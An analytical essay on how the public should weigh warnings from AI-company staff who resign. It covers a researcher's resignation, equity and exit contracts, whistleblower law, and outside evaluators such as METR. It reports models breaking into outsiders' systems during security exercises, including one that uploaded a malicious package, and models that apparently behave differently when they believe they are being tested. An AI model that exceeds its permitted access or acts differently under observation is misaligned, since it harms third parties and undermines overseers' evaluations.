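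Coxon had also given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, Gizmodo reported. He was the second prominent person to leave Anthropic over safety that year. Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's Safeguards Research Team, had resigned in February with a warning that the "world is in peril". ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, an article for marketing professionals, suggests that audiences treat a single departure as an isolated incident but start to see a trend when a second person leaves. This is plausible, but it is a publicist's rule of thumb, not a research finding. Sharma had a safety role, unlike Coxon, but his letter was vaguer. According to Futurism's *Doom and Gloom*, he wrote that he hoped to study poetry and cited a book on a philosophy called "CosmoErotic Humanism".

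Politicians noticed Coxon within days. Gizmodo wrote of "a freakout on Capitol Hill", and ContentGrip mentioned a Senate briefing in its headline. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Senator Bernie Sanders had responded to the resignation and was planning a bill for a pause. In 2025 Sanders had already called for a halt to new data centres, so Coxon cannot be credited with changing his mind, but did give an existing campaign support from inside the industry.

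Forlini complained that Coxon had left the public anxious without answering the essential question of what to do. Coxon had made proposals, and he gave more detail to WIRED. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he suggested Anthropic and OpenAI first agree on limits to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. International agreements could follow. Forlini's complaint is fairer on behalf of ordinary readers, because they can't make such agreements and Coxon addressed his closing appeal to people who work in the labs.

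Anthropic responded mildly to WIRED, saying it had always acknowledged the dangers of advanced AI as well as the benefits, and pointing to its research on how models reach their decisions. The company has also argued for legally enforceable ways for competitors to coordinate the development and release of powerful models, so Coxon and his former employer were closer on the remedy than the headlines suggested.

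### How long he had worked there

Coxon said that the three years mentioned in his post covered two employers. He joined OpenAI in 2023, according to a Business Insider report that Gizmodo cites, and worked on major projects there, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. He moved to Anthropic in 2026. Published accounts of his time at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months, and one headline placed all three years at a single lab.

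The best figure for Coxon's time at Anthropic is the four months he gave to Mills. It fits what he said elsewhere in that interview, that Anthropic's staff receive their first shares after six months and that he left two months before his would have vested. He must therefore have started around the beginning of May. Of his three years at the two companies, he spent roughly two years and eight months at OpenAI.

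Most headlines nevertheless called him an Anthropic researcher, which was true on the day he resigned but misleading about where he had gained most of his experience. His statement that many at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes drew on more than two and a half years of working there. His knowledge of Anthropic came from four months in one spring and summer, which is long enough to learn how colleagues talk about the future but too short to watch a company through several releases or see whether it keeps a difficult promise when a rival is ahead.

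This also weakens some of his favourable remarks. He told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two companies he knew. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also ranked Anthropic above OpenAI that summer, but by a smaller margin. Gonzales reports that its safety index gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C, and gave both a D+ for preparing for existential dangers. The grades cover policies and disclosures up to early June, before the Hugging Face attack, so they are only a rough check on an insider's impression.

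### The colleagues who agreed with him

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was correct and that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to find one.

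Samuel Marks, the head of Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, also wrote in support, stressing that he spoke for himself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also said that researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but have no reliable way to align them.

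Hubinger and Marks's agreement supports Coxon's claim about what AI builders believe, because they are senior AI builders and can report their own beliefs directly. This holds even if they read the same essays as Coxon or talked to him over lunch. Their agreement is weaker evidence about whether AI will in fact kill people. The three men are colleagues from one company and have much the same information, so Goldman's warning about counting dependent opinions applies in full to that question.

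Hubinger also did not endorse Coxon's date, though many readers will have thought a senior scientist was endorsing it. Coxon wrote of extinction by the end of the decade, or about 2030, while Hubinger was referring to the ten years to 2036. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2036 might give a much smaller one for the next four years, and "could kill us all" is true at either figure.

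Both men spoke while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had filed confidentially in June, at a valuation that Nolan says could approach $2 trillion. Few companies would want their head of alignment to announce at such a time that they had no plan for their most serious problem, so it is less likely that either man was speaking to please the company. Still, they may not have risked much, because Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most willing to talk about danger.

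Stanciuc drew attention to the decisions Coxon and Hubinger had made. Both accepted that the risk was real and that stopping alone might let someone more careless take the lead. Coxon concluded that he could no longer work under that reasoning, while Hubinger stayed. Their knowledge of the technology cannot explain the difference, since Hubinger had the more relevant job and had observed Anthropic's safety work for longer. They disagreed about what a responsible person should do, a question on which neither has special expertise.

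### Objections to his authority

Coxon's critics had a fair point about his job. A pretraining researcher learns how fast models improve and what goes into building one, but other people do most of the work on alignment and on assessing whether a finished model is safe. The question at the end of his post was about a reinforcement learning run, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. He was close enough to follow the discussion and may have followed it well. In Collins and Evans's terms, he had contributory expertise in making models more capable and probably interactional expertise in making them safe.

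It was harder for critics to argue that money motivated Coxon. "I left before any of my equity vested", he told Mills, adding that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Mills contrasts him with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, when they had presumably received their shares. Waiting two more months for equity to vest would have taken little effort, so Coxon's departure is good evidence that he was sincere. But he lost the shares by resigning, and would have lost them even if he had said nothing. By speaking out, he risked no longer being welcome at other AI companies.

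He still owns shares in OpenAI, though it is unclear which way they would bias him. He could profit if his warnings make AI look powerful and valuable, but lose money if they lead to the temporary ban he said might be necessary. He also criticized OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic, which he would be unlikely to do if he were trying to promote OpenAI. He was right to disclose the shares, but under the test set out earlier, a critic would still have to explain how owning them made him more likely to give a false warning than a true one.

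Coxon has since gained another personal stake in the issue. He told WIRED that he might become an independent commentator on AI, and he spoke admiringly of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI could escape control. He might instead join an auditing body. Gizmodo remarked that he would now have more choices than a week earlier. Those prospects could affect what he says in future. They could have motivated the original post only if he foresaw the response, and 150 million views would have been very hard to foresee.

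Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who founded a project to build human-level AI, raised Coxon's earlier ties to effective altruism in an essay that September. So did the Capital Research Center, a conservative American group that investigates nonprofits. The objection has some merit, because somebody who was frightened before joining an AI company would be frightened whatever the company was like. Their warning therefore gives the public less new information than one from somebody who joined with an open mind and became frightened there. This applies to many people in the field, some of whom took jobs at AI companies on the advice of careers advisers from the effective altruism movement. The objection doesn't weaken what Coxon reported about his colleagues, since Hubinger and Marks could have contradicted him but supported his account instead.

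Pirate Wires, a technology publication, reported that a public relations firm had booked interviews for Coxon although he had denied having help from third parties. If the report is right, a citizen using Anderson's checklist would rate him lower for honesty, because he misdescribed his own publicity. Hiring a firm to handle interview requests is otherwise normal for a private person whom many journalists want to reach. The report has no bearing on whether AI companies can control their models.

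Coxon told TIME that the word "doomer", which some people used to dismiss him, was "kind of insane", because anyone could look up what the companies' chief executives had said in public. This is a good reply to the charge that he was eccentric, but it also makes him less important as a source, since readers can find the executives' views without him. His own contribution was the claim that the executives are more afraid than they sound.

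Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for doubting that language models will lead to human-level AI, disputed Coxon's timing but found his account plausible. Marcus shares few of the assumptions common at the AI companies and has spent years telling people there that they are wrong about how fast the technology is moving. His partial agreement therefore supports Coxon's account more than another signature from an Anthropic employee would.

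### What Coxon saw and what he predicted

Some of Coxon's statements describe things he heard or worked with, while others are forecasts, which his job at the company helped him much less to make.

| Coxon's statement | What it rests on | How others could check it |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI fear that it could kill everyone | Conversations at two companies | Ask them; Hubinger and Marks have answered |
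| Anthropic's staff understand the stakes better than OpenAI's | Over two and a half years at one company, four months at the other | Surveys of staff at both |
| Anthropic is not cutting corners on safety at present | Four months on a team outside safety research | Company records and outside audits |
| Models notice when someone is testing them | Daily work with models | Experiments and test transcripts |
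| Competition will make companies skip safety steps | Reasoning about incentives | The companies' later conduct |
| Control of AI could be lost by the end of 2027 | His forecast of technical progress | Wait, though "could" is hard to refute |

He made the last prediction in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. His most frightening statements, in the lower rows of the table, are much more dramatic than what he saw himself. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but worried that it would have to later. According to Gonzales, he also said that current systems were not a threat to civilisation. Someone who read only the headline could easily have thought he had seen something terrible happen.

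Even Coxon's remarks about his daily work need careful reading, including his statement that models "know when they're being tested". The day after he resigned, Anthropic published an assessment, summarised by Gonzales, of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to outsiders' computer systems during security exercises. The company had connected the exercises to the open internet by mistake. In one of them, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic had at first said that the models appeared to believe everything they met was part of the exercise. It withdrew that statement as too strong after finding that the models had discounted or misread signs that they were on the real internet. When testers told Mythos 5 unambiguously that its actions were affecting the real internet, it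 mostly stopped.

Models may mistake the real world for a test, as well as recognize a test when they are in one. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and still had trouble saying what its models had believed. "They know" is an engineer's shorthand for this less certain finding. A careful outsider would learn more about this subject from Anthropic's assessment than from Coxon's interviews, although Anthropic chooses what to publish and found the fourth incident only while collecting material for an outside evaluator.

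### Hinton, Aschenbrenner and Robinson

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75. He had worked there for ten years, since the company bought a small business he had founded with two of his students. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to think about the effect on Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. He did not accuse the company of anything or disclose any secrets. He said he had once thought that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did.

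Newspapers readily saw Hinton as important because he had shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. He also received a Nobel Prize in 2024. People rarely discussed his financial motives, as he was past the usual retirement age and had little left to gain from his career. But Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thought the fear of extinction was badly overblown, so the public could not decide whom to believe by that award alone.

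Some of the sharpest criticism of Hinton came from people who had spoken up earlier. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models. Hinton told CNN that concerns such as hers were less "existentially serious" than the prospect of machines taking over. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise protests by Google staff before she left, objected that he had not supported colleagues like Gebru when he might have lost something by doing so. Her complaint concerns his conduct and priorities, so a person can accept it and still think he is right about where the technology is going.

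OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, after about a year on its Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo calling the company's security inadequate against theft by foreign governments, and had shared it with members of the board. The stated reason for firing him was that he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a safety document he had sent to outside researchers for comment, with the sensitive parts removed. He also said he had turned down equity worth close to a million dollars by refusing to sign an exit agreement.

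OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his later claims. It also said it had dealt with one security breach he discussed, and told the board about it, before he joined. If so, he did not witness that incident first-hand, but he could still judge the security he found when he arrived.

Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays arguing that human-level AI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Many people in Silicon Valley and Washington read it. He then started an investment fund based on that forecast, so he has a large financial stake in other people believing that AI will advance quickly. In his favor, he also loses money if he is wrong, unlike most forecasters.

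Aschenbrenner and Coxon both thought that extremely capable AI might be only a few years away, but they drew nearly opposite conclusions. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to keep its lead over China and expected a government project to build the technology, while Coxon wanted the companies to slow down and feared a global race. What they had learned inside OpenAI did not settle what governments should do, because that depends on how China would respond and how much risk a country should accept.

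David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit the company by early October 2026 and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Of the four, Robinson had the most useful job for judging whether a company's safety reports give a fair picture of what its staff know, because whoever directs such a report sees both the evidence it includes and the evidence it omits. But "broken" is a general judgment of that experience, and specific examples are more useful to outsiders, such as a test result that a company left out or an objection that was overruled to meet a deadline.

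How long these men had worked at their companies is a poor guide to what they could tell the public. Hinton had been at his company by far the longest but said the least about its conduct, while Aschenbrenner made specific claims about security after roughly a year. Access to documents and meetings depends on a person's position, so a newcomer on the right team may see more than a veteran elsewhere. Hinton's decades of research did give him a better basis than Coxon had for forecasting how neural networks might develop, but LeCun also had decades of research experience and disagreed with Hinton about the risks.

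### The people who leave quietly or stay

Most people who leave a company never publicly explain why. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI without a public campaign. Futurism reports that before leaving, he sent an internal message accusing the company of turning his team into a propaganda arm and discouraging research critical of AI's effects. That message became known, but others like it may not have. Some former staff have also signed agreements that restrict what they can say. The number of public warnings therefore doesn't show how many departing staff were worried. If 100 people leave a company in a year and two of them warn the public, the other 98 may have left for better pay, or half of them may have been just as worried and kept quiet.

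A single resignation is also weak evidence that a company is reckless, because at least one can be likely at any large company. Suppose a well-run company has 5,000 employees, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of resigning with a public warning. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^5,000, or about 92%. At a reckless company of the same size, where each employee is three times as likely to do it, the chance is 99.9%. Learning that somebody has resigned in protest therefore multiplies the odds that a company is reckless by 0.999/0.92, or about 1.09, and should move an undecided listener from 50% to 52%.

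The number of resignations would be more informative. With the same rates, exactly seven in one year would multiply the odds of recklessness by about 15. But these rates are invented and nobody knows the real ones, so we can't tell whether two prominent departures from Anthropic in a year are many or few. The calculation also treats each employee's decision as independent, but Coxon asked his colleagues to act, and one resignation may encourage the next.

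What a person says after resigning can be much stronger evidence than the resignation itself, especially if it includes something others can verify. Newspapers and social media, however, favour short, frightening statements from people with famous employers, published when the subject is already in the news. The number of views Coxon's post received has no bearing on whether it is true.

Resignation is also an unusual way to dissent. The appeal to pace development that AI company employees made that summer had more than 1,300 signatures by Nolan's count, many times the number of people who have resigned publicly. Reporters could not profile every signatory, and anyone who learned about the industry only from its departures would miss them and might conclude that the employees who stay are not worried.

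The public is even less likely to hear from staff who are satisfied with their company's approach. They have no occasion to announce it, and a researcher staying at Anthropic, for example, is not news. If one of them did defend the company in public, listeners would have reason to be wary, because an employee with a good salary and unvested shares might say the same thing whether or not it was true.

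## How pay, contracts and access give employers influence

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, so those employees lose money when the company's value falls. The companies also draft the agreements that staff sign when they leave, and they decide which outsiders can examine unreleased models. Each of these gives an employer some influence over what the public hears about AI risk.

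### Shares and vesting

A company typically promises a new employee a number of shares that vest, or become the employee's own, in instalments, often over four years. An employee who leaves forfeits any shares that have not vested, as Coxon did. Employees keep their vested shares after resigning, but the value of those shares still depends on how the company does.

Anthropic offered its stock to the public at $83 a share in November 2026, and Fortune reported the price roughly 45% higher in early December. Someone with 10,000 vested shares would have held $830,000 of stock at the offering price and about $1.2 million at the later one. A 10% fall from the later price would cost them about $120,000.

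Many real employees own far more. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held a combined $232 billion in equity when the company went public, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That averages almost $44 million each, but people who joined when the company was small probably hold most of the total, so the average is a poor guide to what a recent hire owns.

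The fear of losing unvested shares is a much stronger reason to keep quiet than the fear of lowering the share price. If the same employee is due another 10,000 shares that have not yet vested, resigning or being fired would mean losing all of them, worth $1.2 million. Criticising the company in public might lower the share price by 1%, which would cost the employee $12,000 on the vested shares.

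Going public also reduces a company's influence over its staff. People who own shares in a private company can usually sell them only when the company arranges a sale, so it can decide who takes part. Once the company is listed, employees can sell to anyone, normally after a waiting period of up to six months. Those who have sold most of their shares have less to lose by speaking out.

Owning shares can bias people in different directions, because a shareholder has a reason to say that the technology is powerful and also a reason to say that the company has it under control. Anthropic's governance rules treat financial interest as a possible source of bias. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose "financially disinterested" trustees choose a majority of the board. Employees other than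 the co-founders get a special class of stock that carries votes on a few matters and no claim on profits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right about the votes, people with a great deal of money in the company can overrule its financially disinterested trustees.

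### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

Vested equity normally belongs to the employee for good, but OpenAI's contracts once allowed the company to take it back. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that the company was asking departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising it and prohibited them from revealing that the agreement existed. Company documents allowed OpenAI to cancel the vested equity of anyone who did not sign a release, and to exclude former staff from the sales where they could turn their equity into cash.

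Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and resigned in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement for departing employees. By refusing, he risked losing equity that he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth and that the New York Times valued at about $1.7 million.

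His refusal is better evidence of sincerity than a resignation alone. Coxon lost his unvested shares simply by leaving, whereas Kokotajlo had already left and could have kept his equity by agreeing not to criticise the company. It is much less likely that somebody would pay that price for the freedom to make a criticism they did not believe. (Whether Kokotajlo's forecasts are accurate is a separate question.)

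The day after Piper's first report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published incorporation documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that contained such provisions. He may have signed without noticing them, but they gave the company the same power either way. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity and released them from the non-disparagement terms unless those terms bound both sides.

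OpenAI never carried out the threat, but it wouldn't have needed to if the threat kept people quiet. Nobody outside the company can tell how many people signed and then kept a serious concern to themselves.

Anthropic had used similar terms on a smaller scale. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on LessWrong that some of the company's severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses. He said the company was removing them and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

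In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies to stop using contracts or the threat of lost equity to prevent criticism over risk, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. Hinton and Bengio endorsed the letter.

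### Legal protection for people who warn

The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". Training a model that nobody knows how to control is generally legal, so those protections may not cover an employee who reports it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars frontier AI developers from retaliating against covered employees who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

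Employees can take such a report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Developers may not use a contract to stop them, so an agreement like OpenAI's could not lawfully block the report. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the concern. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the company's decision to punish them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

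The act still does not cover much of the testimony in the public debate. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably excludes a pretraining researcher such as Coxon. It does not cover contractors, or anyone's posts on X or newspaper interviews. Someone who has seen a bad test result can also meet the requirement of a "specific and substantial danger" more easily than someone who believes that competition is slowly making the whole industry careless.

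Other laws protect some of these people. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act shields employees who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report suspected lawbreaking, but not those who give it to a reporter. Since Anthropic's shares began trading, its staff can also use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of public companies who report suspected shareholder fraud. An engineer who thought the company was misleading investors about safety might therefore have more legal protection than one who thought only that it was endangering the public.

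The European Union's whistleblower directive sometimes protects people who go straight to the public, for example when they have good reason to believe danger is imminent. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees and void waivers of its protections. The bill would protect reports to officials and managers, but not to journalists.

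### Where the researchers and the money went

Universities are the most natural place for experts to work independently of AI companies, but a growing share of new AI PhDs have gone into industry instead. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that this share rose from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020 in the United States and Canada. Justen's figure of 71% is nearly the same, so most of the shift happened before ChatGPT was released. The paper also reports that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021.

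Working at a university does not guarantee independence either. For *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla examined the published career histories of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. The Abdallas compared the industry's strategy with that of tobacco companies, which once paid for research to create doubt about smoking. The comparison suggests a possible motive for the funding, but it does not show that the money changed the professors' conclusions. A company may also fund researchers who already agree with it.

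Both studies predate the current boom. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60% a year earlier, while universities still led in highly cited papers. In other words, academics still produce influential ideas but seldom train the systems people worry about most.

The gap in money is even wider. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as showing that the company has raised $141 billion and committed to spending about $800 billion on computing. In October 2026 Canada and Germany promised more than $200 million to LawZero, the nonprofit laboratory that Bengio founded to build safer AI. That is an enormous grant for a nonprofit, but only about one seven-hundredth of what Anthropic has raised. A researcher who wants to run experiments on the most capable models therefore has to work for a company or get its permission.

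### Access by permission

In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, unusual access to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the arrangement. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held around 15 interviews and went through Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models.

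METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact anything non-public and "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers can examine only part of the evidence. Anthropic said it redacted the material because rival developers could use it to speed up their own work.

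The part that remains public is mainly an analysis of benchmark scores. On Anthropic's index, scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the difference: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less finely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Outside statisticians can debate which is right, but no outsider can debate the redacted material. METR writes that much of that material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together, so it is the evidence that would benefit most from additional readers.

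METR negotiated some useful terms that let it state its overall conclusions about risk freely and tell readers whether a finding depended on something they were not allowed to see. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This gives readers a rough idea of how much they are taking on trust, and a better one than they get from most statements by company staff.

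Members of the British parliament asked to see the rest. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter dated 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", White wrote, calling it a trade-off that the company continued to assess. The committee's chair replied the same day under the same title (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and pointed out that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish a document, but not a reason to withhold it from a committee that can keep it private. His argument is a good one, because letting a few legislators read the document in confidence would add little to the risk of rivals copying Anthropic's methods, although leaks do happen.

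Anthropic could refuse because it had given METR access voluntarily. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had declined that September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

### How independent are the evaluators?

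*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out Anthropic's own standard for people who examine its models. They need expertise and should neither own shares in the company nor depend on it financially or operationally. The update argues that outside evaluators are necessary because the company cannot publish safety-relevant information that would help criminals or competitors.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works out of a research centre which also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties, Gyges argues, would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that free tokens are worth money, that a staff of about 35 cannot monitor a company of thousands, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement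 at any time. A bank supervisor, by contrast, works for the government and has legal authority for every request.

METR discloses many of these facts itself. It relies on donations, and its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to disclosing any conflict it can't remove. Gyges also traces some of METR's money to philanthropists who invested in Anthropic, and this kind of influence extends well beyond METR.

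METR's record is a fairer test of its independence than its friendships are, and it has criticised Anthropic repeatedly. In May 2026 it reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI speeding up AI research. METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", and criticised, among other things, a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator protecting its friends would be unlikely to have published either finding. The objection that Anthropic can withdraw its permission is harder to answer, because METR's history of criticising the company gives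 it no legal rights.

Even a fully independent evaluator would face a more basic difficulty. Cotra (2026) works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity. She points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could show to be true or false. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with long-established rules. Without such rules, an AI evaluator has to use judgement, so it is very important that other experts can see what that judgement was based on.

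### Do companies silence warnings?

OpenAI's exit agreements are the clearest evidence that a frontier company tried to restrict criticism, since the terms were in writing and tied to a large sum of money. It is harder to argue that companies stop their staff from speaking out after 2024, because people still working at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning. Nolan singled out that endorsement as the difference from earlier resignations.

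People who work closely with the companies have also criticised them. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, led a September 2026 paper on AI that speeds up its own development, with co-authors including OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder. The day after it came out, he told reporters in Washington that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models". He argued that companies often run unreleased models with important safeguards switched off, so their published safety tests may not reflect how staff use the models (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan thought this might have contributed to some recent incidents but did not name one. OpenAI and Anthropic have each acknowledged that safeguards were off during tests in which their models broke into other companies' systems.

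The companies tolerate a good deal of frightening opinion but are much stricter about releasing evidence. An Anthropic scientist can say publicly that AI might kill everyone, but METR could not publish most of the data that best supported its more modest conclusion about the speed of research. The public therefore hears many alarming statements from people inside the companies and has few ways to check them. Readers who can't see the data have to judge claims by who is making them, which gives job titles more weight than they should have.

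Anthropic may have sound reasons for the secrecy. If its methods would help rivals build dangerous systems sooner, publishing them could increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and readers cannot tell from the redactions alone which reason mattered more.

### Do companies profit from alarm?

Other critics suspect that AI companies want the public to be afraid. Some of them see talk of danger as advertising, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. Such suspicion dates to at least February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

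Anthropic's share sale offers a rough test of whether the company thinks fear of AI attracts investors. Mowshowitz found that its filing mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering and played the danger down "quite a lot". Mowshowitz takes the risk of extinction very seriously and may be quick to notice when others do not. Even so, if Anthropic had thought that fear attracted investors, it would probably have given the risk more prominence, especially since investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk.

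The filing is more consistent with a company that profits from looking responsible. Its cover presents Anthropic's unusual legal structure as part of its commitment to safety and gives the responsible development of AI as the company's public purpose. Customers and new staff may well prefer the company that seems most careful, and it can only seem careful if people believe AI carries risks. This gives Anthropic an interest in people being moderately concerned about AI, but not in Hubinger's remark that it lacks a plan for controlling superhuman systems.

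In the other version of the accusation, companies raise the alarm to hold back their rivals. Marshall, who argued at Talking Points Memo that a pause would favour the leaders, added that it would let them earn money from ordinary AI products and postpone expensive research that was unlikely to pay off before they sold their shares. The theory fits one of Anthropic's positions well. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the company will not slow down alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together. But a company that sincerely feared a race would take the same position, because stopping alone would give the lead to a competitor.

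The rules a company supports, and the effect they would have on its business, are more informative. White notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz, AI that improves AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. A binding limit would therefore restrict the part of the business that the company considers most important. That counts against the accusation, but only a little so far, because supporting a law in an essay requires almost no sacrifice and the details could still favour whoever is ahead when the limit takes effect.

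OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. The following year, the company opposed California's SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost over $100 million to train. Critics who thought OpenAI wanted heavy rules to burden smaller rivals should have expected it to support the bill, because small companies would have been exempt. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI was more willing to support regulation in general than a specific bill that it faced.

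### Leaving or staying

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Bengio asks staff at these companies who care about safety to resign. He addresses the researchers he trained and those who trained on his work. He argues that safety teams are not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that a company must reach recursive self-improvement first because only it will use the technology well, and he doubts that governments will act in time.

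Bengio writes that for years he played down colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe", because he loved his research. He was a university professor for most of that time, so his account suggests that attachment to one's own work can distort judgement even in people who own no company shares. People who leave a company may keep that attachment.

Bengio is also recruiting. He tells readers that LawZero has money and a plan but lacks time and "people like you". He gains if safety researchers take his advice to leave, but this is no reason to think him insincere, since he would presumably want them to leave even if they joined someone else.

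He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all that staff have far more information and resources than the public, which they can sometimes put to good use. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing a stage of training in 2026 to improve safety after a series of incidents. That September OpenAI also shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which its safety chief said had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Someone had to run those tests and report the bad result, and a company with no worried employees might have run fewer of them. Still, the companies slowed down after their models had broken into other people's systems, so the incidents may have done more than the staff to cause the slowdown.

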